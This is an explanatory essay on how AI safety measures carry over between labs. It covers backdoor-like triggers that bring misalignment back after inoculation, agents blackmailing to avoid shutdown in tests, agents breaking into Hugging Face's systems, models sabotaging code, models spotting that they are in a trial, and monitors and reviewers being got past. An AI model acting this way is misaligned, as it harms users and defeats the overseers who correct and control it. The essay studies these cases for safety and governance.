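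In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that quite ordinary instructions can also trigger misaligned answers. After they trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, it gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking instruction did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

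In another experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked its name in the format of those 90 examples, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more copies with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Tested without the instruction, seven of the ten almost never gave that name. With the instruction restored, nearly every answer was Hitler, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often produced the name. When told to be funny in roleplay, some identically trained copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

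Most of these models would have passed a test that included no special instructions. In real use, companies and users write their own instructions, and a lab cannot try them all in advance. So inoculation may work less well in real use than it appears to in the lab's standard tests.

A lab would probably use the method differently from these experiments. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, but the models here mostly learned from answers written by others. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, using answers that each model had written itself. For GPT-4.1, using its own answers reduced misalignment from about 22% to 12% under the exact training instruction and removed it under similar and opposite instructions. It also helped considerably with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with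 Qwen3-32B, so a lab cannot assume that the improvement carries over to its own model. Training on written-out reasoning also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which instructions would bring back bad behaviour. Their small inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under the training instruction. They tested many other instructions, comparing the model's internal state just before it answered with its state during the inoculated training. The more similar the states, the more often the bad behaviour returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Similarity of wording gave a correlation of only 0.67. If the measure also works on larger models, a lab could use it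 to choose which instructions to test.

Inoculation is still useful because, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, it often removes misbehaviour under ordinary conditions and makes it rarer under many others. They found the same weakness in two better-known remedies, mixing good data with the bad and training on good data afterwards. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25% of the time when they asked it to format its answers like code.

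### A method that worked at more than one lab

The clearest case of a method that worked at a second lab is one that began at Anthropic. In a test of what the company calls agentic misalignment, an AI agent learns that someone plans to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail that person. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop such behaviour in Claude, Anthropic's model. Training on examples in which Claude simply did not misbehave reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which it also explained its values reduced them to about 3%.

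They then tried training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. A small amount of this data cut the rate to about 1%, even though the conversations looked nothing like the test. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

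Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations close to the test, which made its test result misleading. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way.

Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents. A large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues report that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, showed that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

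Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports an attempt to adapt both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote down the traits it wanted, then generated documents about a Gemini that had them and conversations in which Gemini showed them. It then used four tests that differed from this training. In the first, the model acted as a therapist while a simulated patient tried to get it to confirm delusions. The second was a version of Anthropic's blackmail test. The third put the model under pressure to break rules to reach a target. In the fourth, a second AI spent five turns trying to provoke a lapse.

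The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, mildly on some and significantly on others, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. The documents helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. At first, models trained on the documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them. An early set of conversations also taught the model to ask for clarification too often, even in response to "What is 1+1?".

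This is encouraging evidence that training on well-reasoned conversations can work on another company's model and inside its training process, but the test was not fully independent. The team revised its data until the method worked and used the five-turn test to guide the revisions, so the gain on that test is weaker evidence than the gains on the other tests. The team also started from a version of Gemini that had not been through all of Google's post-training, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a released model. A lab that copied the published method without weeks to spend on it might see a much smaller effect.

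OpenAI has had a similar result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to ordinary training a small number of realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Training only on health conversations also improved behaviour in other fields. The benchmarks all measure the same trained model and many overlap, so they are not 53 separate trials. OpenAI also used a different method from Anthropic and Google, so its result supports the general approach more than any particular method.

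The evidence for documents is much less consistent. They worked well at Anthropic, worked at Google DeepMind after a long search, and made no clear difference to agents at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic and Google wrote about the character of the model they were training, while OpenAI used stories about AIs in general. OpenAI also left out the safety training that might have reinforced the documents' effect. Documents also do not seem to protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found no benefit, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents did not prevent the misalignment that follows when a model learns to cheat on its tasks.

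All three labs measured success mainly in tests, so it is still uncertain how far these gains carry over to real use. Blackmail scenarios have also become a familiar target for safety training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures and found current models from the leading labs sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new scenarios.

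## Frontier safety frameworks: one lab's policy becomes an industry's

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company describes how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards it will have in place if it finds any. Unlike a new training method, which changes a model, the framework governs the decisions of the company that builds it.

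Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would make a model dangerous without further safeguards. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives people with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. By making these promises in advance, a company decides what is too dangerous before it has a finished product to sell.

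No trial has measured whether frameworks reduce risk. Nobody randomly assigned labs to adopt one, and the catastrophes that frameworks should prevent are too rare to count. So frameworks have no first result that could have shrunk at later sites, as the result for tight blood sugar control did. Their history can only show how a practice changes as it spreads.

### From one company to a dozen, and into law

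METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict protections. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also counts Shanghai AI Lab. On either count, at least seven of the 20 companies that had agreed to publish a framework had not yet done so.

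Lawmakers then used the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but that clause lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's code of practice is stricter on this point. A company that signs it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, so that it always has a next threshold to watch for.

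Under the Californian approach, an official mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. A company can therefore break the law more easily if its promises are demanding, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Anthropic now has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. This separation at least lets a company set stricter goals elsewhere without making them legally binding.

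### What later adopters kept and left out

METR compared the 12 frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
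| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. The Canadian firm Cohere has four. The elements that every company adopted tend to be the easiest to promise. For example, METR counts an intention to explore oversight as meeting that element, while a condition for halting development could prevent a company from releasing its next product.

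The least common element is a commitment to try hard to get the best out of a model when testing it. Without that effort, a model may seem unable to help with a weapon when a determined user could get that help from it. The model then stays below the threshold and the company owes no new safeguards. Magic and xAI both have thresholds but do not make this commitment.

The frameworks differ in which dangers they cover. All but Cohere's mention biological or chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's name misalignment or loss of control as a category of risk. Some omissions are reasonable. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which may be the main risks for a company whose models are not among the most capable.

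A count of elements measures fidelity only in the written policy. A firm condition and a loose one count equally, just as no one could tell from Ontario's figures whether a surgical team had used its checklist or only ticked the boxes. For example, xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The count also leaves out provisions that let a company relax its safeguards, and these provisions are common among the companies with the highest counts.

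### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor, and after consulting governments. From October 2024, a much broader exception allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

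*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six of 13 frameworks judged a model's risk at least partly against rivals' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and all but Amazon's have every element on METR's list. OpenAI added its provision in April 2025, on the conditions that it would publicly announce any reduction in protection and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others did the same. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower exception for security.

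These provisions are based on the reasoning that a company prevents little harm by guarding an ability that users can get elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning safely. A company would have to judge a rival's model and safeguards from the outside, and even its own models are hard to judge. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. Some harms also grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models to do more damage than either would allow alone.

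Small exceptions can also add up. Suppose every company allows itself to release a model that is 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten such releases, the newest model is 63% riskier than the model that was riskiest at the start, although no company has exceeded its allowance.

Competition also affects what a promise to pause can achieve. Suppose five labs each plan to release an unsafe model to a fifth of all users, and the harm is proportional to the number of people who use these models. If one lab holds its model back and four fifths of its users switch to a rival, total harm falls by only 4%, and the lab has lost most of its customers. If all five hold back, the harm falls to zero, and no lab loses customers to another. Multiplying the lone lab's result by five would give a predicted reduction of only 20%.

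A single lab's pause would understate what a joint pause could achieve, whereas the single cocoa farmer's trial overstated what the whole industry would gain from the new method. The example assumes that every lab takes part. If a sixth lab stayed out, many users would switch to it, and the benefit of the joint pause would shrink. The example also leaves out the influence that a lone pause might have on governments and other companies.

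### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its policy that no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company's main argument was that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a bad incentive. Crossing a threshold triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. This problem exists wherever an organisation applies its own test and bears the consequences of the result.

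The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will at least maintain its existing AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

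In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and giving its reasons for continuing. The reports also cover models it uses only internally, if it thinks they add significant risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals for security, alignment and other areas, but these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic had changed its promises before. In 2023 it said it would define Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 without defining Level 4. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for Level 4. But that policy lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised in the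 original.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the 2026 rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a costly and therefore convincing signal of danger, and might have pushed governments to act. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was too high but defended the release anyway, it would attract much less attention. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They add that if regulation is the only solution to the competitive problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

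They are less worried than others about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because they already thought Anthropic unlikely to honor it and partly because the exception about rivals had always made it conditional. They would rather have a company explain its limits honestly than retain a promise it would not honor. They value Anthropic's reports on internal models, which no other company published in a structured way, and its promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

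They argue persuasively for honesty, but less persuasively that the reports make up for the lost promise. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Another industry has better data on whether such arrangements improve behaviour.

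### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

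The programme had ten principles and over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Companies had to reduce their waste, for example, but the programme didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress. No outsider had to verify the assessments. One of the association's board members called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

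King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used government records of toxic emissions to see what the programme achieved. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

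Total emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions relative to similar facilities more slowly than non-members did. Someone using a before-and-after comparison, like the one that made England's catheter programme look successful, would have credited Responsible Care with much of the fall.

A stricter analysis compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between firms. The result still favoured the non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. In this analysis, only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 provide information about the programme's effect, so there is much less information overall. King and Lenox therefore found no evidence that the programme helped its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

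Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The programme may have led the rest of the industry to improve too. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. One explanation the researchers offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the benefit.

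The study also shows that the organisations that volunteer for a practice are not always the ones best suited to it. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that a firm with a poor record can use membership to look like the rest if outsiders cannot easily judge its performance.

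King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which an earlier study judged highly successful. Fewer companies took part, they competed less, and the institute could pass its findings to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. It did so twice, and one case ended in a shutdown. They use this comparison to propose that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". This is a hypothesis based on two industries that differ in many other ways.

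Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme says a modern management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that his research with Lenox had helped bring about improvements, according to a federal report.

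### Early and late adopters of quality management

Responsible Care was a single programme with fixed membership rules, so it offers little evidence about how the reasons for adopting a practice change over time. Some evidence comes from American hospitals that adopted total quality management, a set of methods for continuously improving everyday work. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity*, combined a survey with existing records on more than 2,700 hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones tended to adopt the standard version and gained legitimacy, meaning others approved of them for having it.

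The hospitals that copied the standard programme most closely were often not the ones that gained most in efficiency, so high fidelity was a poor sign of success. But hospitals chose when to adopt the programme and how much to adapt it, so better managers may explain part of the early adopters' gains.

The same could happen with frameworks. Anthropic had to work out what its thresholds meant for its own models, while a company that adopts a framework in 2026 can copy the usual headings and satisfy customers, investors and, to some extent, the law. A reader might see little difference between the two documents, and would learn much more from watching how the companies test their models and decide on releases.

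### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in September, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent auditors or evaluators.

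Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of the two most detailed arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
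|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
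| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell the public about limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. But Apollo's staff cannot publish what they learn from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

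Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

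The other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but does not think the programme fulfils the pledge.

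Anthropic's arrangements also vary. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, describes three tiers of access. Only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

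The practice has thus already changed between the first lab and the second. Part of the difference could be temporary, since OpenAI calls its programme a first phase. According to the syndicated report, Anthropic also wanted more control over publication at first, but softened its position during negotiations.

Measured against King and Lenox's proposal, METR's staff at Anthropic are much better informed than anyone who reads only published reports. They are less clearly outsiders, because Anthropic chose them and can change the arrangement. They cannot stop a release, and their main sanction is publicity. Governments can impose stronger sanctions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

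By late November 2026 the assessments at OpenAI had only just begun, so there was no evidence yet on whether they change what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Outsiders should be able to judge access and resources fairly easily from the first reports. To judge how much weight a company gives the findings, they would also need to know what it had planned to do before the evaluators reported.

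## How to read an AI lab's internal trial of a safety measure

In November 2026, much of the safety testing of AI models still took place inside the companies that build them, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A regulator or a rival lab may therefore have to make a decision based on only one internal trial.

Suppose a lab's AI agents write and run code on its own systems. For half of their tasks, chosen at random, an engineer must approve any action that deletes data or changes who has access to it. The lab counts an incident whenever an agent does something it has no authority to do. Incidents occur in 10% of tasks under usual practice and 2% of tasks with approval. The lab announces that approval prevents 80% of incidents and recommends it to the industry.

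### State the prediction

The reader should first write down which labs, models and outcome the prediction is about. For example, the question could be how far approval would reduce unauthorised actions at the five other largest labs, with the agents they will use next year, rather than "Does approval work elsewhere?", which is too vague to answer.

Even a careful document can leave such details open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six reviewers found the argument unusually explicit, but it did not define severe harm, so they had to choose their own definition. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant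 a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the claim covered the model's tools and memory.

The reviewers also wanted to know how long the argument would remain valid, since it relied partly on the AI lacking abilities that the company was trying to improve. The approval trial has the same problem, because its 2% describes one generation of agents, and later ones may propose actions that engineers cannot judge.

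### Check who counted the incidents

The team that designed the approval rule may also decide which borderline actions count as incidents. If it overlooks half of the incidents in tasks with approval and none in the others, the true rate with approval is 4%, and the measure prevents 60% of incidents instead of 80%. The lab can reduce this risk by having someone who does not know which tasks had approval judge the records.

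Ideally that person would also have no stake in the answer. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about whether such evaluators are independent and about the science behind their tests.

Independence is also of little use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated, but they had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

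The result may also depend on whether the agents could tell that they were in a trial, as OpenAI's o3 sometimes could. Good behaviour that depends on recognising a trial may not continue outside it. But if agents take fewer risks because their instructions mention that an engineer will check their actions, that part of the effect should last as long as the instructions do.

### List what the result relied on

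The next step is to list the conditions that made approval work and find out which of them the next lab has.

| Condition at the trial lab | What to find out about the next lab |
|---|---|
| Engineers read each request and believed it mattered | How many requests would each engineer get, and who would support a refusal? |
| Agents could act only through one system | Can agents reach the same data by another route? |
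| Without approval, 10% of tasks had incidents | Which incidents do existing safeguards already prevent? |
| Engineers understood what the agents proposed | Do the agents do work that few people at the lab can check? |

The first condition is the easiest to miss, because committed staff may not notice that their commitment matters. The trial lab could compare engineers who asked to take part with those their managers assigned. If approval worked only for the volunteers, a lab without such people should expect much less benefit from it.

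A written account will probably leave out what the staff take for granted, so an evaluator should talk to them. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

### Imagine the cheapest way to comply

A lab that is pressured into requiring approval for risky actions may look for the least burdensome version. It could put 50 actions into one request, approve requests automatically if nobody objects within 30 seconds, or assign approvals to a junior employee who is afraid to refuse. It could still report that 100% of risky actions had gone through approval.

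A reader who wants to know what a mandate would achieve should predict the effect of the measure as a reluctant lab would carry it out. If engineers there properly read only a quarter of requests, and unread requests prevent nothing, an 80% reduction falls to 20%. An inspector could measure the difference by planting requests that any careful engineer would refuse. The share refused would show how carefully engineers read requests far better than the number of approvals would.

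### Ask what changes if every lab adopts

Requiring approval slows agents down, so a lab that adopts the requirement alone may fall behind and abandon it. That pressure is weaker if every lab adopts it, as with a joint pause, so the measure may last longer than the trial suggests.

If every lab adopted the measure, that could also create a new danger. Labs might replace the engineers with an AI reviewer, and most labs might buy the same one. An agent that found a way past this reviewer could get past it at every lab that used it. Each lab's average incident rate might look good until that happened. The calculation below leaves out such industry-wide effects, because one lab's data contain no information about them.

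### Put a number on it

The calculation uses the risk ratio, the incident rate with approval divided by the rate without it. Here it is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. Its natural logarithm is y = −1.609, and negative values mean fewer incidents with approval. The standard error s is 0.3, about what a trial with 650 tasks in each group would give.

These two numbers come from the trial. The rest of the calculation uses the model with mu and tau, and adds a site selection bias, b, and a prior describing what the reader believed about the industry average before seeing the trial. All four inputs below are guesses.

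| Guess | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the prior | 0 | Approval seemed as likely to do harm as good on average |
| Standard deviation of the prior, v | 0.8 | The average risk ratio was 90% likely to lie between 0.27 and 3.7 |
| Between-site variation, tau | 0.6 | About two thirds of labs are within a factor of 1.8 of the average |
| Site selection bias, b | −0.3 | A lab that runs a trial tends to have a risk ratio 26% below the average |

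The calculation has six steps:

1. Remove the expected bias from the result: −1.609 − (−0.3) = −1.309.
2. Work out how much weight the result deserves relative to the prior: v² / (v² + tau² + s²) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.587.
3. Estimate the industry mean: 0.587 × (−1.309) + 0.413 × 0 = −0.769. This is a risk ratio of e^(−0.769) = 0.46.
4. Find the remaining variance of that mean: 0.64 × (1 − 0.587) = 0.264.
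5. Add the variation between labs to get the variance for one new lab: 0.264 + 0.36 = 0.624. The standard deviation is √0.624 = 0.790.
6. Calculate the 90% range: −0.769 ± 1.645 × 0.790, or −2.069 to 0.531. As a risk ratio, this is about 0.13 to 1.70.

A new lab with incidents in 10% of its tasks should therefore expect a rate of around 4.6%, but anything from 1.3% to 17% is plausible. There is about a one in six chance that incidents rise, which could happen if engineers give agents looser instructions because they expect a colleague to catch any mistakes.

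A larger trial at the first lab would hardly improve the prediction for a new lab. With an unlimited number of tasks, s would be 0 and the weight would rise to 0.64, but the range for a new lab would still be about 0.12 to 1.53.

The guesses matter much more. Each cell below gives the middle estimate for a new lab, followed by its 90% range.

| | b = 0 | b = −0.3 | b = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau = 0.3 | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.79) | 0.45 (0.21 to 1.00) |
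| tau = 0.6 | 0.39 (0.11 to 1.43) | 0.46 (0.13 to 1.70) | 0.55 (0.15 to 2.03) |
| tau = 1.0 | 0.55 (0.08 to 3.87) | 0.62 (0.09 to 4.32) | 0.69 (0.10 to 4.83) |

One trial is good evidence that approval would help nearly everywhere if labs differ little, but weak evidence about any particular lab if they differ a lot. The bias mainly shifts the estimate, while a larger tau (more variation between labs) also widens the range.

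The bias formula also connects tau and b. If one of ten labs runs a trial and tau is 0.6, a correlation of only about 0.17 between benefiting from approval and running the trial produces a bias of 0.3. If tau is 0.3, the same correlation produces a bias of 0.15. A reader who lowers their estimate of tau should therefore usually lower their estimate of the bias too.

The estimate also depends on the reader's prior. A reader with no prior opinion would give the trial full weight and get a middle estimate of 0.27, with a range from 0.06 to 1.19.

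### Where the guesses could come from

Nobody has enough trials from different AI labs to estimate tau, so a reader has to borrow an estimate from other fields. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) used 18,368 medical trials from 1,635 meta-analyses to build priors for reading a single trial. Tau was typically about half the size of the average effect. In the approval example, that would make tau about 0.45 and the range for a new lab 0.14 to 1.16. But medical trials usually test treatments under strict protocols, so the effect of a measure that depends on staff and management probably varies more.

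Van Zwet and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring tau, using simulated trials that resembled the real ones. The usual 95% confidence interval from one trial contained the average effect across similar trials only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time when the result was statistically significant. Their own intervals, which allowed for tau, contained it 93% to 94% of the time. Their method has no term for site selection bias, so b has to be estimated another way.

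A value for b could come from the comparison of single-centre and multi-centre trials by Dechartres and colleagues. They found a ratio of 0.73, whose natural logarithm is −0.31, close to the value of b in the example. Their ratio adjusted for trial size was 0.85, which would make b about −0.16.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, tried to separate selective publication from other reasons why results shrink. They studied nudges, which are small changes, such as reminders or simpler letters, that encourage people to do something without forcing or paying them. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government teams, the average increase was 1.4 points. Those 126 were all the eligible trials the teams ran, published or not.

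Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. Without that selection, the academic trials would have averaged about 3.6 points. Most of the remaining gap arose because the government teams used different kinds of nudge. The comparison therefore does not show how much less effective the same nudge becomes when a government adopts it.

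In an earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that selective publication could explain the entire gap. They estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. They also reported that the typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, while the typical government trial had about 10,000.

A reader of a lab's trial should therefore ask how many other measures the lab tested. Suppose it tested ten useless measures, each with a standard error of 0.3, and published only the best result. On average, that result would look like a 37% reduction in incidents. If the lab reported an 80% reduction, luck of this kind couldn't explain most of it. But in smaller trials with a standard error of 0.8, the best of ten useless measures would typically seem to prevent about 71% of incidents.

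Asking experts for their guesses also risks overestimating the effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists expected the average nudge in one set of trials to add 4.98 percentage points, but it added 1.61. They predicted that nudges to exercise would add 2.5 gym visits a week, but the nudges added one visit every six weeks. This optimism is a reason to centre the prior near zero.

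People with direct experience may forecast better. In the 2020 study, the median forecast for the government trials was 4 points among all forecasters and 1.95 among people who worked on nudges professionally. The actual result was 1.4. Engineers who have run approval systems might also give good estimates, provided they have no stake in selling one.

### Choose a less willing lab for the next trial

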